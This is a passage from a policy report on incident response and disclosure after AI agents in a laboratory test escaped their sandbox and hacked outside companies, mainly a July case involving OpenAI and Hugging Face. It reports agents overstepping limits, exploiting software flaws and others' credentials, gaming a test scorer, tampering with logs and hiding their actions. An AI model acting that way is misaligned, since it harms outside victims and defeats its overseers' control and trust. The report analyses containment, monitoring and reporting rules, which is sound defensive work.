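The laboratory can affect the result without lying, because it decides which runs to search, when a suspicion is firm enough to mention and how to describe it. OpenAI's first public statement about the events of July was accurate only on a narrow reading and left out the earlier warnings. The laboratory may also be a customer of the victim, as OpenAI was of Hugging Face, or may offer free computing power that the victim would like to accept.

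Victims also have a reason to describe the intruder as extraordinarily capable, because that makes the intrusion less embarrassing. Larkfield's customers, for example, may ask why it left a weakness open. A laboratory that wants attention for its model's abilities might readily agree with that description.

#### Outside lawyers

Larkfield's lawyer can make cooperation safer by agreeing on terms early. One useful term pauses the legal deadlines for suing, so that Larkfield doesn't lose its claim by spending a year on a joint investigation. Larkfield shouldn't give up its claims in return for technical information, because it needs that information within hours, before it can know what the claims are worth.

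The laboratory's lawyers have a duty to the laboratory, and companies often have a law firm commission the technical investigation in the hope of keeping the findings confidential. This doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although a law firm had overseen the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. Larkfield should ask for the underlying logs and transcripts and not depend on seeing a report, even if a court might later order the laboratory to hand one over.

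#### Security firms

A security firm, such as the one OpenAI hired after July, can check whether the logs support a timeline, and it risks its reputation if it gets this wrong. But the client normally chooses the questions and decides what to publish. An investigation would be more useful to Larkfield if Larkfield and the laboratory chose the firm and its questions together and received the findings at the same time, even if the laboratory paid the full cost.

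Critics quoted by CyberScoop have asked why Anthropic and OpenAI don't rely more on established incident response firms. According to Johnson, they complain that the two companies depend too heavily on a small group of little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research. This complaint is fair when investigators need to know how an intruder moved through a network or what it stole, but weaker when they need to know why a model behaved as it did, because most incident response firms have little experience with that question. The July case required both kinds of expertise.

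#### METR's proposal for regular investigations

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, a deeper investigation of the most serious cases. METR published the proposal about a week after OpenAI disclosed its role.

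METR wants these investigations to examine how far the misbehaviour went and what caused it. Investigators would look at which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it.

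This requires a great deal of access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers train a model without part of the training data and see whether it behaves differently. The whole process could take weeks or months, so METR proposes a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts sooner.

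The inquiry at OpenAI by researchers from METR and Redwood Research was closer to the narrow kind. Its agreed questions did not cover which training had produced the behaviour. An investigation with the access METR asks for could have tested whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had told them how it would score them.

METR has a weak bargaining position, though, because it needs laboratories to invite it in. It has run pilot projects on risk assessment with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It could lose access by being too harsh, a worry that the researchers at OpenAI acknowledged. A public body with the power to demand evidence would not have this problem. A CyberScoop story linked in Johnson's article describes a bill that would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks.

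The proposal also helps victims less than it helps people who want to prevent the next incident. Larkfield first wants to know what happened to its files, which the narrow inquiry could establish. It shouldn't have to wait months for an explanation of the model's training to find out.

### Cases at other laboratories

Agents had been exceeding their limits well before July. In May 2026, METR published a *Frontier Risk Report* based on non-public information and access to models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from sandboxes or gave themselves more privileges, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. METR also said that Anthropic had reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Many of these incidents would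 have had no outside victim.

In some later cases, a laboratory was running the agent. According to Johnson, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies that said over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson's article links to a *Wall Street Journal* story about Google's Gemini hacking three companies, which the newspaper called the first known breakout by Google's AI. It also links to an NPR story from 8 August about Meta's AI breaching an outside firm because of a sandbox error during security testing.

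In July, Hugging Face found its intruder itself, but OpenAI's investigators traced the account at the software-package platform. The owner of such an account may depend entirely on the laboratory to learn of an intrusion, because if the agent used a valid credential and broke nothing, the owner may have no reason to check the logs.

The owner of an affected account needs to know which account it was, when the agent used it and what it read. A general announcement that a model "hacked real organisations" doesn't provide those details. Many owners could need a call. Many researchers at frontier companies told CyberScoop that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If there were a thousand, and one in fifty reached somebody else's system, twenty owners would need a call. The one in fifty is only an illustration, and the researchers' figure is a guess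 about events that nobody was monitoring well.

In the CyberScoop opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents ran through the software supply chain, meaning the outside packages and services that software is built from. The July agents, for example, reached the internet through a package store. A laboratory searching for unknown victims could therefore start with its package traffic, and tell the makers of the package software as well as the owners of the machines the agents reached.

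### The ten US practices

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that covers much of what a laboratory would have to do for such an exchange to work. It consists of ten voluntary practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices | How they could help a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Somebody at the laboratory expects the call and can stop the agent |
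| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | The laboratory may notice before the victim does |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The records survive, and the intrusion ends |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents | The same agent is less likely to return |
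| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | The victim hears from the laboratory directly |

#### Inbound reports

NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to create channels through which affected outsiders can report an SI control incident or send information about one. This is one of the cheapest recommendations and could be one of the most valuable. A general customer-service address would be a poor choice, because whoever reads the messages must recognise that a complaint about strange logins may concern another department's test. The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. As part of a drill, a laboratory could have someone posing as a victim phone at the weekend, and time how long the caller takes to reach someone who can look up the running tests.

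#### Evidence

The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. As part of the first practice, the agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that an operator sets up for one task and then discards. This makes it harder for agents to leave notes and keys for their successors, but it also makes evidence easier to lose, so a laboratory has to copy the logs somewhere the agent can't reach before discarding each machine.

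#### Shutdown

Under the first practice, operators should build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. They should also have a written policy for responding to defined scenarios and systems that enforce it automatically. For example, a laboratory could decide in advance that its systems will immediately stop any agent that makes an unapproved connection to another company's server, whoever is on duty. Such a rule would have taken the decision away from staff at OpenAI, who misjudged a suspicious run in June and let it continue.

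The agencies ask for particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the files that make it work) or run a model without monitoring. An agent that did either could keep running after the laboratory stopped the original run, and the laboratory's assurance to Larkfield would then be wrong.

Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after hearing about the relevant risks. At OpenAI in July, the people who decided to restart the evaluations did not know about the agents' message board. Involving executives would help only if the warnings reached them. But pausing shouldn't have to wait until an executive is available.

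#### Affected parties

The eighth practice, coordination with affected parties, calls for the laboratory to deal with the victim as well as with regulators and the press. To clean up, Larkfield needs to know which systems the agent reached, what it took, where it put the material and whether it is still running, and it could reasonably expect the laboratory to share this information. The second practice adds partnerships with independent auditors, who could check before an incident whether the laboratory's reporting channel works and whether its logs would contain those facts.

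### Do the practices leave victims without a procedure?

The TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticised the playbook for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response for cloud systems and could gain business if more companies felt unprepared. That interest is a reason to check the criticism against the guidance rather than dismiss it.

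NIST, NSA and CISA address the practices mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026) writes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices focus particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The July test involved both. Companies that only use agents, such as the one that set off Harrow's trouble, are a secondary audience to whom the practices "may also apply".

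A victim can't carry out most of the ten practices. Larkfield can't limit the agent's internet access, test the laboratory's monitors or create the laboratory's reporting channel. It benefits if the laboratory does these things, but it can't insist on them because they are voluntary.

NSA (2026) took a broader view when it announced the guidance on 20 October, calling it "particularly crucial" for network defenders in the AI and cybersecurity industries and for people protecting national security systems. Defenders at a laboratory will find it useful. A defender at Larkfield could learn what to ask a laboratory for, but would find little about what to do on the first night.

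Larkfield has other guidance for handling the intrusion itself. Nelson and colleagues describe how to handle an intrusion from any source, and CISA and the FBI published advice on fast, automated attackers at the turn of December. Zurier reports that FBI Director Kash Patel said Countershift was also meant to "streamline reporting" so that news of an intrusion immediately reaches people equipped to respond. Victims therefore have a procedure for the intrusion, but not for the week of phone calls with the company whose agent caused it.

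The agencies are aware of at least part of this gap. NIST's list of future work includes evidence collection and information sharing as well as clearer responsibilities. Three additions would help Larkfield most: a time limit for answering an outsider's report, a minimum period for keeping run records, and a standard list of facts that an operator gives to anyone its agent breaks into. A good laboratory could adopt all three now. The time limit should probably be in hours, since OpenAI took three days after first calling Hugging Face to work out that the intruder was its own.

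## Disclosure: whom to tell, when and in what words

Many other people need to hear about the intrusion before Larkfield and the laboratory finish comparing their records. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should first work out which decisions a report will inform, then set its deadline and contents accordingly. Companies can do the same. A customer who has to replace a stolen key needs a few facts within hours, while a regulator deciding whether to investigate needs more facts but can wait longer.

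### Five audiences

| Audience | What they have to decide | What to tell them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose data the agent reached | Whether to change passwords or watch for fraud | Which data, and whether the agent read, copied or published it | As soon as the company knows whose data it was |
| Owners of other accounts the agent used | How to secure the account | Which account, when, how the agent got in and what it did there | The same day |
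| Makers of flawed software | How to fix the flaw and whom to warn | A working description, the version, and whether an agent has used the flaw | The same day, in private |
| Authorities | Whether to investigate or warn others | What the rules require, with the unknowns marked | By the legal deadline, sometimes 24 hours |
| The public | Whether the intrusion affects them, or came from them | Effects, exact times and unknowns | Usually once the intruder is out |

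Knowing why an intruder broke in is little comfort to the people whose data it reached. The July agents were looking for test material, but they put rows from a private dataset in a public repository. Harrow, the dental software firm, holds patient records on behalf of dentists, so it would normally notify the dentists, who would then decide what to tell their patients.

#### Owners of abused accounts

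In its 28 July update on the four outside accounts its models had used, OpenAI promised to keep notifying "service owners directly". The service owner is usually not the account holder. A laboratory may have only the account holder's username, in which case it has to ask the service to pass on a message and later check that it did. An unexpected email about an AI using someone's account looks like a scam, so the service should send the message through its usual channel and leave out any login link.

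These owners also need to know because investigators may mistake them for the attackers. The agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that belonged to real users, and an investigator who traced a malicious upload to one of these credentials could have suspected its owner.

The notice must state correctly how the agent got in. In its July update, OpenAI said that the credentials for all four accounts had been publicly exposed. One of these accounts, used to relay traffic, appears to be the application on Modal. OpenAI explained in its August report that this application did not require a login at the address the agent used, and that the agent had exploited the application itself. An owner who relied on the July update might have changed a password and left the actual vulnerability unfixed.

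#### Makers of flawed software

OpenAI first reported a flaw in Artifactory to JFrog on 6 July, ten days after agents had exploited it and nine days after OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the package store. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), published on 27 July, says that OpenAI disclosed the flaws "responsibly and immediately". "Immediately" may be fair if the delay is measured from when OpenAI's staff understood a flaw, but it is generous if measured from when the agents first used one.

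JFrog fixed its cloud service and told customers who run their own copies to install an update. OpenAI mentioned only "third-party software" on 21 July and named JFrog's Artifactory on 28 July, after JFrog announced the fix. Waiting was sensible, because naming a product before a fix exists helps attackers find the flaw. But it was also risky, because the agents had left some of their attack files in a publicly readable account.

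JFrog added on 5 August that OpenAI had been running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". It did not say which event it meant, though agents had been exploiting Artifactory since May and escaped again after the July rebuild. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that JFrog had not disclosed how many flaws there were or what access an attacker would need to use them. Customers most needed to know the access required, so they could decide whether to update that night or the following week.

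### Reporting rules for the victim

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that controls the data, to a privacy regulator | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large firms in listed sectors, to a national cyber authority | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
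| US securities rule of 2023 | Listed companies, to investors | An incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it does |
| California's breach law | Businesses, to affected residents | Theft of certain kinds of personal information | 30 days |
| US critical infrastructure act (CIRCIA) | Covered operators, to CISA | A substantial incident | 72 hours, once the final rule is in force |

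The GDPR also requires companies to warn the people affected directly if the risk to them is high. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and dropping the requirement to report less serious breaches, so companies should check the current version.

CIRCIA dates from 2022, but its reporting duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reported that a federal funding gap had stopped CISA from holding the public meetings planned for March and April, and would probably delay the rule again.

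None of these deadlines depends on who sent the agent or why. The GDPR covers both accidental and unlawful access. Under NIS2, the victim has to report within the first 24 hours whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and it can honestly answer yes and correct this later. Both laws allow reports in stages.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. If it already knew then that they had reached personal data, its 72 hours to report under the GDPR ended on 16 July, the day of its public notice. But it was still assessing that day whether the intrusion had affected customer data. It later found that the agents had read five customer datasets and some records of search queries. Outsiders can't tell whether those records identified anyone, so they can't tell whether Hugging Face had to report or when the 72 hours began. The securities rule did not apply, because Hugging Face is privately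 owned.

Harrow has forty staff, which probably puts it below the usual size threshold for NIS2. Under the GDPR, it would have to tell the dentists without undue delay, and they would have to tell the regulator. American health privacy rules also require a supplier to tell the dentist, within 60 days at most.

A larger company may have to file many overlapping reports. Healey cites a US government count of 13 forms and ten websites for reporting incidents to federal agencies. Only three of the 22 agencies that required reports accepted another agency's form. A company that fills in every form from one dated list of facts can save time and avoid giving two regulators different accounts.

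### Did OpenAI have to report the intrusion?

Several writers concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to disclose what its agents had done. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported, citing Politico, that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. That is probably right, though less clear-cut than the report suggests, and European rules point toward a duty to disclose.

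#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

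In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition to the July case. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, and none occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

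The evidence of deception is stronger than when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In August METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had spent days trying to trick the test's scorer and had tried to tamper with logs. A lawyer could still argue that a test scorer does not count as monitoring under the law.

The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of the test's own targets. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exception.

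They consider the last condition the hardest to satisfy. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The July intrusion came nowhere near that. But the law's list of ways a model might cause such a catastrophe includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escape from the developer's control, and the July agents did both. A reasonable lawyer could have advised OpenAI either way on whether it had to report the incident. If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

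The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary of them that leaves out company names. KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with unnamed law enforcement and other government authorities.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition with a 72-hour deadline, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

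#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack, after learning that its model was involved.

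OpenAI could argue that the duty to report did not cover the internal research model that did most of the damage, because that model was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and it also ran code on a Hugging Face machine. OpenAI could still argue that the harm was too small to be "serious" under the Act, but the code of practice specifically mentions cyberattacks, so a report was more likely than not due by 25 July. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for missing that date, because its power to enforce these duties began on 2 August.

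The claim that "no laboratory had to disclose it" is therefore right about public disclosure, but for confidential reports to authorities it is doubtful in California and probably wrong in Europe. None of these AI rules requires a laboratory to tell the company its agent broke into, which is a more serious gap for Harrow.

#### Proposals to widen the rules

Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer often can't know whether an incident meets conditions like California's until someone has investigated it. They would instead require reports of events likely to change the government's view of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities or failed security, even if nobody was harmed. To avoid punishing laboratories that test thoroughly, they would let companies combine some reports and submit them anonymously.

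An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have come closer to this by giving developers 72 hours to report certain incidents, including a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of severe harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) contrasts SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, with SB 53, the narrower law he later signed.

An incident report under California's SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can file one too, so a victim such as Harrow doesn't have to rely on the laboratory to inform the state. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law, and an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that tougher rules could also protect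 OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Incident reports require too little information to hinder them much.

### The notices of July and August

| Notice | What it disclosed | What it left open | What later changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An AI agent had reached internal datasets and credentials | The model, the operator and any effect on customers' data | Five customer datasets were involved |
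| OpenAI, 21 July | Its models were responsible, during a test with reduced safeguards | When it found out, and which other companies were affected | The description of the main model, and the account of motive |
| OpenAI, 28–29 July | Four outside accounts, the package software's name and the outside reviewers | The four services' names and the earlier warnings | How the agent got into the application on Modal |
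| OpenAI, 26 August | A chronology with warnings going back to May | The name of "Organization 1", and why staff let the June run continue | |

Hugging Face's first notice has held up best, because the company identified the main things it didn't know. It also told users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The notice's main weakness was that it placed the activity only "over a weekend", without dates or hours that another company could compare with its own records.

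On 21 July OpenAI referred to "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested a product about to go on sale. A week later it explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI put this correction in a dated update above the original text and left the original wording unchanged. That preserves the record, but a reader who skips the updates still gets the wrong impression, so it would be better to mark the sentence itself as corrected.

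Hugging Face also corrected its account after publishing its technical report on 27 July. According to Dubach, it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. It also stopped describing the five datasets as challenge solutions and wrote instead that their names and files suggested a connection to the challenges. Dubach recommends labelling each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected, and argues that changing a claim is a failure only if a company does it silently.

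Disclosures continued after the August report. On 2 October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI was revealing more agent activity while California's attorney general demanded further details.

### Notice before attribution

Hugging Face published its notice of the breach four days before anyone knew whose agent was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that, as of 20 July, Hugging Face had not named an attacker or a model and was still checking customers' data.

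Publishing this early can spread a wrong guess. Hugging Face mentioned an unrestricted open-weight model as one possibility when, according to Axios, the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Readers could easily have mistaken that possibility for a finding. An intruder can also learn from an early notice that it has been detected, though the agents had already lost their access by 16 July.

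Waiting for attribution would have been worse. Users could replace their tokens without knowing who the intruder was, and Hugging Face had no way to know that attribution would take only four more days. Many intrusions are never attributed. Silence doesn't prevent speculation either. By 25 July OpenAI was responding publicly to "speculative details circulating" about the incident, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Once a company has contained an intrusion, it should therefore publish what it knows about the effects and timing, and leave its theories about the culprit out of the first notice.

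Technical details need more care, because attackers can read them too. Elastic, a security company, used Hugging Face's technical report to match each stage of the intrusion with detection rules that its customers could switch on. Someone who wanted to imitate the agents could have studied the same report, but Hugging Face had already closed the weaknesses it described. For a flaw in widely used software, the victim should hold back the details needed to exploit it until most users have had time to install the fix.

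Network addresses are less useful here than against an ordinary criminal group. The July agents worked through public services and other people's accounts, so a published list of addresses could lead companies to block innocent users while missing the next agent. Descriptions of behaviour, such as a data-processing machine repeatedly fetching commands from a public dataset, are more useful and won't go out of date as quickly.

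### "Rogue AI" and "test gone wrong"

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the claim that the models "went rogue" to OpenAI, but the company's notice of 21 July does not contain the word "rogue".

The word "rogue" correctly conveys that the agents knowingly went beyond their limits. But it also suggests that they had turned against OpenAI or had aims of their own, when they were largely still trying to do well on the test OpenAI had given them. It also obscures the operator's role. As Dubach points out, people chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions.

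"Test gone wrong" has the opposite fault. It includes OpenAI's role but makes the intrusion sound like a laboratory equipment failure with no outside victim. It also implies that nobody could have expected the intrusion, although OpenAI's staff had seen agents break out of their limits in May and June. Willison's phrase "accidental attack" makes clear that there was an attack, but "accidental" presupposes that the operator was not careless.

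Each company also has an interest in how people describe the event. Truesec noted that Hugging Face, whose business depends on open-source AI, could benefit from a story in which open tools succeeded where closed ones had failed. Hugging Face's advice to keep a model ready for emergencies was still sound, but readers should know about the company's interest.

A plainer description would be "AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so." This identifies the operator and the victim without implying how careful OpenAI had been.

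### A model notice

Larkfield can't write that sentence on its first day, because it doesn't yet know who ran the agent or what instructions it had. Its first notice could read as follows:

> **Intrusion at Larkfield: notice of 6 March, 17:00 UTC.** An intruder was active on our file-processing servers from 02:10 on 3 March to 09:40 on 5 March (UTC). It copied files from 12 customer accounts, and we have written to all 12 owners. We have not found that it changed or published any files, but we are still checking. All customers should replace access keys created before 5 March. We think, with moderate confidence, that the intruder was probably an AI agent, because it worked through both nights and quickly tried new methods when one failed. We don't know who ran it or whether anyone told it to break in, and we have not seen its instructions. We ask anyone who was running AI agents with internet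 access during the intrusion to check their records and call our security desk, which is open day and night. We will update this notice by 17:00 UTC on 9 March, and will date and mark any corrections.

Larkfield loses nothing by including the request to operators. If Hugging Face had included such a request on 16 July, along with exact times, OpenAI might have checked its own tests when it called the next day as a customer.

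Larkfield leaves out its suspicion that a laboratory was responsible. At this stage it might put the probability at one in three, which is enough to justify a private call but not a public accusation. If the laboratory's records later match, Larkfield can update each answer separately:

| Question | Updated answer | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| What acted? | An AI agent using the laboratory's model | High: both companies' logs show the same actions |
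| Who ran it? | The laboratory, during a test | High: the laboratory confirmed it and supplied the run records |
| Did anyone tell it to break in? | Apparently not | Moderate: the instructions limited the agent to the test's own machines, but the laboratory chose which records to show |

The last answer may stay at moderate confidence for months, and Larkfield shouldn't raise it merely because the laboratory has been helpful.

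In its own notice, a laboratory also needs to say when its staff first saw signs of trouble. OpenAI could have written on 21 July that it was still looking for earlier warnings. That would have been accurate at the time and would not have needed correction in August.
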